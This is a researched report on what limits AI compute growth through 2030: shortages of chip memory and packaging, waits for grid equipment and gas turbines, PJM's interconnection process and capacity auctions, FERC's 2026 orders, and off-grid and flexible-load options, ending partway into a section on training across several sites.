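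Training runs have fallen behind the study's path. Growing from 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030 would require an almost sevenfold increase each year. Power and chip supplies have grown at least as fast as the study projected, so they don't explain the lag. Labs have instead used much of their compute for experiments and serving customers, a choice the study left open.

### Which part of the chip is short?

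About 16 weeks before an AI chip ships, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes its logic circuits, which do the calculating, on a disc of silicon called a wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic circuits fast enough to keep them in use. About eight weeks before shipment, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This last stage is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS.

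Epoch AI estimates that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops, but they had almost no other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging, so more supply had to come from new production lines.

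Chip packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Memory then ran short. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), published in May, reports that all three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory had effectively sold out, and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. Some customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

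Memory is therefore most likely still the bottleneck in late 2026. New chips also tend to need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the older H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025.

The shortage is limiting growth but has not stopped it. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million Nvidia H100 chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. The number of chips it shipped rose about 65 percent, and the rest of the gain came from a more powerful chip model. Across the industry, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI.

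Logic wafers could run short next. Nvidia's new Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and AI will take a larger share of the most advanced production. A wafer shortage would be harder to fix than the one in packaging, because it takes about two years to expand an existing factory and four or five to open a new one.

### Transformers, switchgear and skilled trades

A finished chip also needs a building that can power it. Transformers lower the incoming voltage to a level the equipment can use. Switchgear, the switches and circuit breakers between the transformers and the equipment, directs the power and cuts it off during a fault.

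Large transformers have some of the longest waits. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a single insulated component that has a quoted wait of three to five years, and the transformer can't ship without it. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have their main production lines booked three to four years ahead. Most other critical equipment, including switchgear, takes over a year. New factories won't shorten these waits soon. The plant that Hitachi Energy announced for South Boston in September 2025 isn't due to open until 2028.

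A three-year wait for transformers and switchgear doesn't always delay a project by three years, because the largest companies order them while still planning a site and pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. Some buy from Chinese manufacturers, often through American brokers. A new developer with less money has fewer of these options, so the shortage affects who can build as well as how much is built.

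Evidence on electricians and other skilled trades is more limited. Knuhtsen and colleagues mention inflated wages and on-site housing at Abilene, where companies have had to attract workers from elsewhere. They also describe a move towards prefabricated modules, which arrive partly assembled and reduce the skilled work needed on site. These measures suggest that skilled workers are scarce, but that companies can partly solve the shortage by spending more and moving work into factories.

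Prefabrication has limits. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius planned to finish the first 50 megawatts in four months. The outer building went up very fast, but deliveries were late and fitting the cooling and electrical systems took much longer. SemiAnalysis estimates that the job took ten or eleven months. That is still quick for the industry, and the job overran because almost nobody could have met the original schedule.

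### Was half of 2026's capacity late?

Sightline Climate (2026), an energy data company, estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 wouldn't open by the end of the year. It counted at least 16 gigawatts due across roughly 140 projects. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that up to 11 gigawatts of this showed no sign of construction, although such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that, of 110 projects due in 2025, 26 percent were late and another 10 percent had quietly changed their target dates.

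TechSpot later wrote that these percentages of data centres in the United States would be "delayed or canceled", but Sightline's estimate was global and covered only late openings.

Even if Sightline was right, capacity would grow rapidly in 2026. Latitude Media reported that the planned 16 gigawatts was nearly triple what developers had built in 2025, which was somewhat under 6 gigawatts. If half of the planned capacity was delayed, 8 gigawatts would still open, about 40 percent more than in 2025. If 30 percent was delayed, about 11 gigawatts would open, roughly double the 2025 total.

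SemiAnalysis disputes Sightline's estimate. Its forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1 percent in six months, and its forecast for rented data centres by less than 5 percent. Knuhtsen and colleagues also found that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more under construction than the 5 gigawatts Sightline counted for the whole United States. They think Sightline included too many projects that were never likely to open in 2026. For example, one developer announced a 5-gigawatt campus with 300 megawatts due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site.

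This objection to the denominator is persuasive, because an announced project with no land, permits or equipment isn't capacity that anyone has lost. But SemiAnalysis sells a competing forecast, and a forecast that hardly changes can still be wrong. Its report also lists serious delays, including one at the Stargate campus in New Mexico. Oracle told investors in June that customers would get capacity there in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis expects first power in 2029, mainly because of a delayed gas pipeline. Epoch AI still lists completion in 2028.

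No full count for 2026 exists yet, but Epoch AI's estimates allow a partial check on the largest sites. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July and Abilene to reach 1.0 million in November. By late November, it put them at 1.48 million and 1.02 million. Prometheus fell short, with 770,000 instead of the 1.0 million expected by October, and had added almost nothing since May. The largest sites seem to be mostly on time, but they belong to the richest and most experienced companies, so we can't infer from them how many smaller projects were late. Epoch AI's data also cover only about a quarter of the world's AI compute.

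### Power and buildings without enough chips

China has plenty of electricity, but American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips and to the memory and machines needed to make them. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of the effect. In November 2026 it had about 81,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

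Cottier and Bye based this estimate mainly on satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that calculated how much computing equipment the buildings could power. Moving fans and water vapour showed which buildings were running. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside, arriving at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even the upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

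Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site's operating buildings have about 170 megawatts of IT power. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts in early November. This difference in power accounts for a factor of 5.6 in the 14-fold gap in computing capacity. The remaining factor of 2.5 comes from the chips, because Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt and Colossus 2 gets about 1,200. Huawei could partly make up for weak chips by using more of them, along with more electricity, but it doesn't have enough chips. All the 910C chips it had sold by the end of March 2026 would amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what Colossus 2 had in late November.

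Memory is the main limit on Huawei's supply of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026. Huawei has also shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand within China exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

The memory gap should narrow to 11-fold by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory is likely to widen from nearly threefold to ninefold. Horinger is still expanding, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Hyperion should have about 3.7 million.

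## Can the electricity grid connect data centres fast enough?

Many American developers can get chips sooner than they can get electricity, which is the opposite of Huawei's problem. PJM Interconnection runs the largest US grid, serving 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC. According to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026), a gigawatt of new demand can appear there within 12 to 18 months. Building the power plants to supply it takes much longer. So far, the grid seems to have affected where and when individual data centres open more than how much the industry builds in total. That could change before 2030, because demand in PJM's region is growing much faster than supply.

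### From the request to the first power

Interconnection means joining a large user or a power plant to the grid. The developer of a one-gigawatt data centre starts by sending the local utility a request that gives the location, the amount of power needed and the date it is needed. In its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, proposes to treat any new site of 50 megawatts or more as a large load, a threshold one-twentieth the size of this data centre.

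Engineers then add the site to a computer model of the grid. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, and check what would happen if a major line failed during peak demand. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) projects that these studies will take two years.

The studies identify the network upgrades needed, which are improvements to the shared grid such as a new substation, heavier wires or an extra line. The developer signs an agreement and puts down money, and the utility orders the equipment and builds the upgrades. Finally, the utility energises the site, which means it tests the connection and switches on the supply. It can do this in stages, so the first buildings run while work on later upgrades continues.

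Most of the wait for a grid connection goes into studies and upgrades. If the utility finishes a two-year study before ordering a transformer that takes three years to arrive, the site gets full power after five years at the earliest. Ordering the transformer on the day of the request could bring power in three years, but the buyer risks paying for equipment that the study shows to be the wrong size. Cutting the study to one year would save a year only in the first case. A new long-distance line can take even longer because it needs permits and land along its whole route.

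Power plants go through a similar process and have often waited longer. PJM found that a plant due to open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021. It used to study applications one at a time, in order of arrival, but now studies them in groups, starting with the projects that are most ready. It expects new applicants to finish the process in one to two years.

### Requests for power that nobody will use

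A connection request costs very little compared with a data centre, and developers don't know in advance which utility will connect them fastest, so they have good reason to apply in several places and build in only one. A company that needs one gigawatt and applies to four utilities adds four gigawatts to the total requested. When it withdraws three of those requests, engineers may have to redo other projects' studies, because the upgrades those projects needed depended on who else was connecting. This lengthens the wait, which gives the next developer a reason to apply earlier and in more places.

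PJM has no single queue for data centres that would reveal the duplicates. It relies on utilities to report the large users they expect, and acknowledges in *Planning* that the same project may be counted twice. The reports can change a lot in a year. ComEd, which serves Chicago, told PJM to expect 11 gigawatts of extra demand by 2040, 6 gigawatts more than it had reported the year before. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their latest figures, and PJM began reviewing them under new guidelines that give more weight to how likely each project is, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026).

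### How much power will data centres need?

Official forecasts show data centres' demand for electricity rising quickly. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency expected the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030 (an average of 108 gigawatts), up from 415 in 2024 (47 gigawatts). For the United States, PJM cites a 2024 estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a government research centre, that data centres will use between 6.7 and 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2028. Both forecasts include ordinary data centres as well as those built for AI.

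FERC quotes a forecast that peak demand in PJM's region will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, 30 of them from data centres. Howland reported in the trade publication Utility Dive that data-centre demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038 (*PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, 2026). These figures rest partly on the utilities' reports, so speculative projects may inflate them.

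Anthropic estimated in July 2025 that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. By Epoch AI's estimates, the country already had about 22 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025, though not all of it was running. Reaching 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028 would take growth of 32 percent a year, or 52 percent if the deadline is the start of 2028. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies that its power capacity roughly doubled, after allowing for more efficient chips. The industry now looks able to reach Anthropic's figure, and may exceed it.

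Supplying 50 gigawatts would still be a very large task. At the 71 percent utilisation that Epoch AI assumes in its cost model, these data centres would draw 36 gigawatts on average, or about 7 percent of American generation in 2023. Adding ordinary data centres would bring the total towards the top of the Berkeley range.

### How a capacity market works

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand on the hottest afternoon and the coldest morning of the year. Some of these plants run so rarely that they can't cover their costs by selling electricity. PJM therefore runs a capacity market, an auction in which it pays plants in advance to be available when demand peaks.

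PJM first forecasts peak demand for a year starting in June. It then calculates how much capacity would keep the risk of a shortage down to one day in ten years, and calls this amount the reliability requirement. Each plant counts only for the output that PJM expects from it in the riskiest hours, so a solar farm counts for much less than its full size. Owners offer their capacity in an auction, where PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. Large users can also sell a promise to cut their demand. Some utilities arrange their own supply outside the auction, and PJM counts that towards the requirement.

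PJM's July 2026 auction fell well short of the requirement (PJM, 2026). The previous auction, in December 2025, was the first in which the region as a whole fell short. The table below compares the two, using figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

| | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Year covered | 2027/28 | 2028/29 |
| Bought in the auction (MW) | 134,585 | 138,318 |
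| Price per megawatt-day | $333.44 (the cap) | $325.00 (the cap) |
| Reliability requirement (MW) | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Shortfall (MW) | 6,516 | 6,831 |
| New, upgraded or reactivated plants (MW) | 774 | 525 |
| Reserve margin (target 20%) | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Quantity times price | $16.4 billion | $16.4 billion |

PJM bought 3,733 megawatts more capacity in its July auction than in its December one, but new, upgraded and reactivated plants provided only 525 megawatts. Most of the increase came from higher ratings for existing plants and from owners who had held back capacity in the previous auction. PJM's capacity requirement also rose partly because the ratings changed. Forecast peak demand, the better measure of growth, rose by 1,375 megawatts between the two auctions, which is still more than twice the new supply.

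If data centres add 30 gigawatts in six years, as PJM forecasts, the shortfall equals well over a year of their growth. PJM could still meet demand in 2028, because the region would have 14.7 percent more capacity than its forecast peak, but it would have less to fall back on if several plants failed during a heatwave. The shortfall makes the supply less reliable for everyone on the grid, including existing data centres, but doesn't by itself stop new ones from connecting.

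### What a gigawatt of capacity costs

At the July price, a gigawatt of capacity costs:

1,000 megawatts × $325 × 365 days ≈ $119 million a year

PJM requires 0.94 megawatts of rated capacity for every megawatt of forecast peak demand, because the ratings already discount each plant's output. A data centre that draws a gigawatt at the peak would therefore need 940 megawatts of capacity, which would cost about $112 million.

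In the auction for 2024/25, the price of capacity was $28.92 per megawatt-day, or about $11 million for a gigawatt over the year. Running and paying off a one-gigawatt AI site costs about $8.5 billion a year in Epoch AI's model, so even at eleven times the 2024/25 price, capacity would account for only 1 to 2 percent of that. Such a rise would barely affect an AI developer's decision to build, although other customers pay the same price for capacity. Higher prices therefore can't be relied on to slow the growth in demand, and the market has to balance by attracting more supply.

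### Why a capped price may not bring new plants

PJM, the governors of its 13 states and FERC agreed to cap the price for four auctions to protect customers, and to set a minimum price of about $175 per megawatt-day to protect investors. July's auction was the third of the four. PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment, because an owner who needs $400 to break even on a plant has no reason to offer its power at a cap of $325.

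Removing the cap for one auction would have helped only a little. Owners offered 139,595 megawatts in July, and PJM bought all but 1,277 of them. Buying those too would still have left it 5,554 megawatts short. The cap could do more harm to future supply, since investors who expect low prices may never propose new plants.

The length of the commitment may matter as much as the price. A gas plant runs for decades, but the auction fixes its capacity payment for only one year. PJM also held the July auction only about 23 months before the year it covered, instead of the usual three years or more. An investor who saw a high price in July had too little time to plan, order and build a large plant by June 2028.

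There is also evidence that money isn't the main obstacle. In February 2026, PJM reported that about 57 gigawatts of power projects had completed its studies and had signed or been offered a connection agreement. Many were still unbuilt. Since 2020, developers have cancelled agreements for about 24 gigawatts, including 13.5 gigawatts of gas plants. PJM blames scarce equipment and local permits. It has a reason to prefer this explanation, because its critics blame its slow studies. Price and physical shortages are also hard to separate, since a developer may cancel a plant when turbines become too expensive for the revenue it expects.

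### FERC's orders of June 2026

FERC has spent much of 2026 trying to speed up connections. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked it to write standard rules for large users across the country. On 18 June 2026, it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. As FERC announced, each had 60 days to justify its tariff, the document that sets its rules and charges, or propose changes to it. The orders covered five subjects:

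- how operators take applications and study them
- how to make the cost of upgrades visible and stop it falling on other customers
- how to treat data centres that share a site with a power plant
- what service to offer users who agree to cut their draw at times of stress
- how to study a power plant together with the large user next to it

The orders did not change any tariffs by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*), and they applied only to areas with a regional grid operator. The law firm White & Case notes that FERC left its wider rule-making open for possible action in other regions. One commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators didn't deal with its concerns (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

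FERC also approved a faster route for power plants that month, which lets PJM consider up to ten large projects a year outside the normal process, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves PJM’s Tariff Revisions for an Expedited Interconnection Track* (2026). Even if this saves the projects years of paperwork, their owners still need turbines and builders.

### The October rejection and the November filings

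PJM's own plan for data centres would have connected large users before there was enough generation for them, on condition that PJM could cut their supply first in a shortage. Users who brought new capacity would have had separate terms. On 9 October, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and its proposed register of such users but rejected almost everything else, according to Troutman Energy Report. FERC found that the curtailment plan intruded on the powers of the states and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

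This decision was a setback for connection speed as well as reliability. If PJM could count on cutting a data centre's supply for a few hours a year, it could connect the site before building all the generation needed for the worst day.

The grid operators filed their main responses to the June orders on 16 November, three months after the original 60-day deadline. Patel (2026) reported in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five of them proposed extensive changes. Howland (2026) reported in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* that, besides PJM's plan, the proposals covered flexible users, rules for those who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs.

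PJM's proposal, Fast Energization, would study power plants and large users together and finish in one year instead of two. Developers would have to put down money much earlier and show by then that they are ready to build, which should discourage speculative requests. PJM would also offer a temporary service to users who can limit the power they draw while the utility builds the upgrades. It asked FERC for 60 days of public comment and a decision within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

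Some large customers think the plan would instead slow both new power plants and new connections, as Miller (2026) writes for the Corporate Energy Buyers Association in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*. The worry is reasonable because a joint study ties each project to more of the others, so a late withdrawal could force engineers to redo more work. Whether PJM's earlier deposits would prevent such withdrawals depends on how large they are compared with the value of holding a place.

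PJM's second filing that day concerned data centres that leave the grid without warning. On 22 July, a routine transmission fault led data centres drawing nearly 3.9 gigawatts to switch to their own generators. *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) describes this as the largest such event in PJM's history. A sudden drop in demand can be as dangerous as a sudden loss of supply, because generators keep producing power nobody is using, and voltage and frequency rise. PJM wants to require data centres to stay connected through small faults. That may mean changing equipment at some sites, but a grid that can lose this much demand in seconds will also be slower to connect new data centres.

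### The emergency purchase

PJM has tried to fill its shortfall with a one-off purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement. In January 2026, the White House and all 13 governors asked for an emergency auction (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). PJM filed its plan on 31 July and planned to start taking offers on 30 September. On 29 September, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months, mainly over how to divide the cost. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026).

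PJM filed an amended proposal on 29 October, described in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). If FERC approves it, offers will open on 1 March 2027 and PJM will publish the results on 10 May. PJM would charge the cost to the utilities and other suppliers that serve the growing large users.

The terms are far more generous than those of the normal auction. Contracts could last up to 15 years, and PJM would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, 71 percent more than the July price. At that price, a gigawatt of capacity would earn about $203 million a year, or $3 billion over 15 years. PJM evidently thinks developers may need both a higher price and a longer contract to build a plant.

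The purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630 because utilities have since lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). The utilities may have removed projects that were never going to happen, in which case the shortage was mostly a forecasting error. But if they removed real projects that had slipped because no power was available, the lower forecasts are a sign that the grid is slowing construction.

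The next regular auction, for 2029/30, is due in December 2026. A large shortfall in that auction would be the third in a row, and PJM's existing rules call for a backstop auction after three.

### Faster in Texas, slower in Ireland

Most of Texas has its own grid, which is run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and is largely outside FERC's control. When a new power plant applies, ERCOT concentrates on the local connection and doesn't make the plant wait for upgrades deeper in the network. If the lines fill up, the plant has to reduce its output, a risk owners accept in exchange for an earlier start. ERCOT also has no capacity market, so plants depend on very high prices during shortages.

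Data centres have been able to grow quickly in Texas. Stargate Abilene is already close to its planned size, although it has its own gas turbines as well as a grid connection. The speed has also attracted speculative requests for power. By late 2025, large users had asked ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, for more than 200 gigawatts, over twice the highest demand it had ever served. A state law passed that year makes new users of 75 megawatts or more pay for connection studies and disclose whether they have made similar requests elsewhere in Texas.

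Ireland has restricted new data-centre connections. Data centres used 22 percent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 percent in 2015, and many of them are around Dublin. After the energy regulator tightened its rules in 2021, the grid operator, EirGrid, in effect stopped accepting new data centres in the Dublin area. In December 2025, the regulator set national terms for new connections, which require large data centres to provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their full demand.

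These terms make an Irish site slower and more expensive to build, but Ireland is a small part of the world market, so they probably shift more computing capacity elsewhere than they prevent from being built. Developers would find the same refusal much harder to avoid across PJM's region, which could host as much as 70 percent of future American data-centre development, according to one estimate submitted to FERC.

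## Can developers get power without waiting for the grid?

Developers can get some power without waiting for the grid, mostly by burning gas at the data centre. In December 2025, Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI argued in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI computing that developers can afford sources that most industries would find too expensive. The argument is strong on price but weaker on timing, because the makers of large gas turbines, the best alternative, have sold years of production in advance.

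### What a year's wait is worth

A one-gigawatt site that runs at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours), which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion, the site itself costs $7 billion a year if its owner writes it off over five years.

| Price of power (per MWh) | Electricity ($ billion a year) | Site ($ billion a year) | Total ($ billion a year) | Increase |
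|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0.53 | 7.00 | 7.53 | – |
| $120 | 1.05 | 7.00 | 8.05 | 7% |
| $300 | 2.63 | 7.00 | 9.63 | 28% |

If a finished site full of chips stands idle for a year, its owner loses $7 billion of its value, 13 times the normal electricity bill for that year. That is about $800 for each of the 8.76 million megawatt-hours the site would have used. The owner would therefore do better to pay up to about $860 per megawatt-hour for a year than to wait for grid power at $60. If the owner had to use the expensive supply for all five years, the break-even price would fall to about $220, still almost four times the normal price.

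This calculation assumes that the chips have already arrived. A developer who expects the delay can order them later, so that only the building sits idle. Everything except the computing hardware costs about $14 billion. In Epoch AI's cost model, the annual cost is only 13 percent of that, or $1.8 billion, because a building lasts much longer than five years. Avoiding a year's delay is then worth paying an extra $208 per megawatt-hour for one year, or $42 for five years. A developer who hasn't started building loses even less, mainly the profit from opening a year earlier. That loss could still be large for a frontier lab, because its customers can switch to a rival.

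### Gas turbines and engines

Developers can generate power on site with gas turbines or engines, which need a gas supply but no grid connection. *The Rise of AI*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, predicts that these machines will dominate new supply for AI for two to five years. It estimates that 75 to 100 gigawatts of new generation will be needed by 2030, which would require American gas production to rise by 10 to 20 percent. The centre openly criticises the shift away from fossil fuels, but the University of Houston's *Growing the US Electricity System* also predicts that gas will meet much of the new demand in the short and medium term, along with solar and batteries. It adds that utilities increasingly require the largest cloud companies to bring their own power or a firm supply contract before they can connect.

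Small machines are the fastest option. Trucks can deliver engines and aeroderivative turbines, which are based on jet engines, and a site can start with a few and add more. Colossus 1 was running within 122 days this way. But small machines usually burn more fuel for the same electricity than a large modern plant, and a site without a grid connection needs spares for when some break down. The earlier calculation suggests that AI companies can afford the extra fuel and the spares.

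Supplying the largest sites is a harder problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, found no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. A plant that large needs a major gas pipeline, and a late pipeline can delay a site as much as a late power line. SemiAnalysis expects this to happen at the Stargate site in New Mexico. Developers also tend to treat on-site power as temporary. Once the site is connected to the grid, the turbines can serve as backup during peak demand.

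A large plant also needs an air permit before construction starts. Under the federal Clean Air Act, regulators have up to a year to decide on a complete application from a major new source of pollution. That is much shorter than the wait for many grid connections, but it reduces the time developers save by not waiting for the grid.

### Turbines sold into the 2030s

Developers who want large gas turbines now have to wait several years. GE Vernova (2025), one of the three biggest makers, reported 62 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved in the third quarter of 2025. The total reached 116 gigawatts by mid-2026 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*) and 122 gigawatts in the third quarter of that year, when the company sold delivery slots for 2032 (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*).

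GE Vernova shipped 5 gigawatts that quarter and signed orders and reservations for 11. At that rate of shipment, it would need about six years to clear its backlog. Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 gigawatts in August and lead times of three years or more, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*.

The queue for gas turbines may shorten. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are expanding production, and the Italian maker Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). If GE Vernova shipped 8 gigawatts a quarter instead of 5, it could clear its current backlog in under four years. Some buyers may also drop out, since a reservation is only a deposit on a future production slot.

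Gas turbine prices have risen steeply enough that a utility could postpone a plant, but an AI developer would probably still buy. GE Vernova expects its 2026 orders to cost about 50 percent more per kilowatt than its 2025 orders. Even if a complete one-gigawatt gas plant cost $3 billion, it would add less than 9 percent to the price of a $35 billion site.

### Solar, fuel cells and nuclear

Solar power avoids the wait for turbines, but running a data centre on it day and night takes a very large installation. In a sunny place, panels average about a fifth of their rated output over the year. One gigawatt of constant supply therefore needs about 5 gigawatts of panels, plus about 18 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. If installed panels cost $1 per watt and batteries $200 per kilowatt-hour, the system would cost $8.6 billion, about a quarter of the price of the data centre. The panels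 would cover around 100 square kilometres.

Money is less of an obstacle than land and weather. Several cloudy days would empty the batteries, so the site would still need gas generators or a grid connection for backup. The generators would burn much less fuel, but the developer would have to buy nearly as many of them. The National Center for Energy Analytics puts large-scale solar five to ten years away because it assumes new power lines to distant solar farms. A data centre beside its own panels avoids that wait, but the Center also warns that many panels and batteries depend on Chinese suppliers, and that problem would remain.

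Fuel cells may be the quickest alternative to turbines. They produce electricity from gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, which creates far less of the pollution that air permits usually restrict. Bloom Energy, the main American maker, said in 2025 that it could power an entire data centre for Oracle within 90 days. It also planned to double its yearly production to 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. That would still be only a tenth of the turbine capacity GE Vernova ships per year at its present rate. Fuel cells also need a gas supply, so they don't help at sites without enough pipeline capacity.

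Restarting a closed nuclear reactor takes a few years, but very few closed reactors can be restarted. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, which its owner later aimed to reopen in 2027. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, which is due to reopen in early 2029. Together they would supply about 1.45 gigawatts, slightly less than Colossus 2 probably needs once cooling is included. Both plants feed the grid, so restarting them adds supply, but data centres still need a grid connection.

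New reactors will come too late to affect the next few years. The last two the United States completed, at Vogtle in Georgia, each took about ten years to build. The National Center for Energy Analytics thinks new nuclear power is feasible in five to ten years, but says the industry first has to rebuild its supply chain.

### Giving up a few hours a year

The grid has spare capacity for most of the year. American power plants have a combined capacity of over 1,000 gigawatts but averaged only 477 in 2023. Some of the difference is unusable, because solar panels don't work at night and some old plants may run for only limited hours. Still, utilities build for the worst days, so Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* describes the grid as oversupplied most of the time. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) argues that the country has enough electricity for its data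 centres but struggles to deliver it to them.

A flexible load is a user that agrees to draw less power when the grid is under stress. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the American grid could take on about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity use. That much new demand is more than three times the country's AI capacity at the end of 2025. The reduction amounts to 22 hours a year with everything switched off, or 44 hours at half power.

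This would cost an AI company very little. In the cost calculation above, 0.25 percent of a gigawatt site's yearly cost is about $19 million. Buying enough capacity in PJM's July auction to cover the site at peak demand would cost $112 million. If promising to stay off the grid at the peak also got the site connected a year earlier, the promise would be worth far more than the lost computing.

The Duke estimate covers the total generation available in each region, but not whether the lines and transformers near a particular site could carry the extra power. The hours when a user must cut back also tend to fall together during a heatwave or a cold spell, so the user may have to cut back for several hours on several days in a row.

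Early trials suggest that data centres can reduce their computing to save power when the grid is strained, at least on a small scale. In Phoenix in 2025, the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 GPUs by 25 percent for three hours during peak demand. Its software slowed or paused jobs that could wait and protected urgent ones. Google also agreed with two American utilities that year to reduce some of its machine-learning work when the grid is under stress. But a site like Abilene has about a million H100-equivalents, and a 25 percent cut is much smaller than the full shutdown that some grid emergencies might require.

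Batteries or backup generators could cover the rest. In July 2026, data centres in PJM's region suddenly switched to backup generators, which showed that they can shed load on a large scale. But to be useful as flexible load, they have to make cuts when the grid operator asks, and by the amount it asks for. Diesel generators would also need permits to run for the extra hours, and regulators have to agree on who may order the cuts. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan over that issue in October.

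### One training run across many sites

If no location can supply several gigawatts, a company can divide a training run between smaller sites. Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt example to test whether the distances between sites would slow training too much. The design uses 23 existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The largest, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces 2 percent of its potential annual output because it runs almost entirely at times of peak demand. The data centres would sit next to the plants, linked by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

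The method is called data parallelism:

1. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of text.
2. It calculates how the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, should change.
3. The sites send these results around the ring of cable and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same change and starts on the next batch.

Epoch AI assumed a very large model, with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training text. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, training would take about 1.8 million steps. Finishing in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds for each step, and the exchange adds to the time each step takes.

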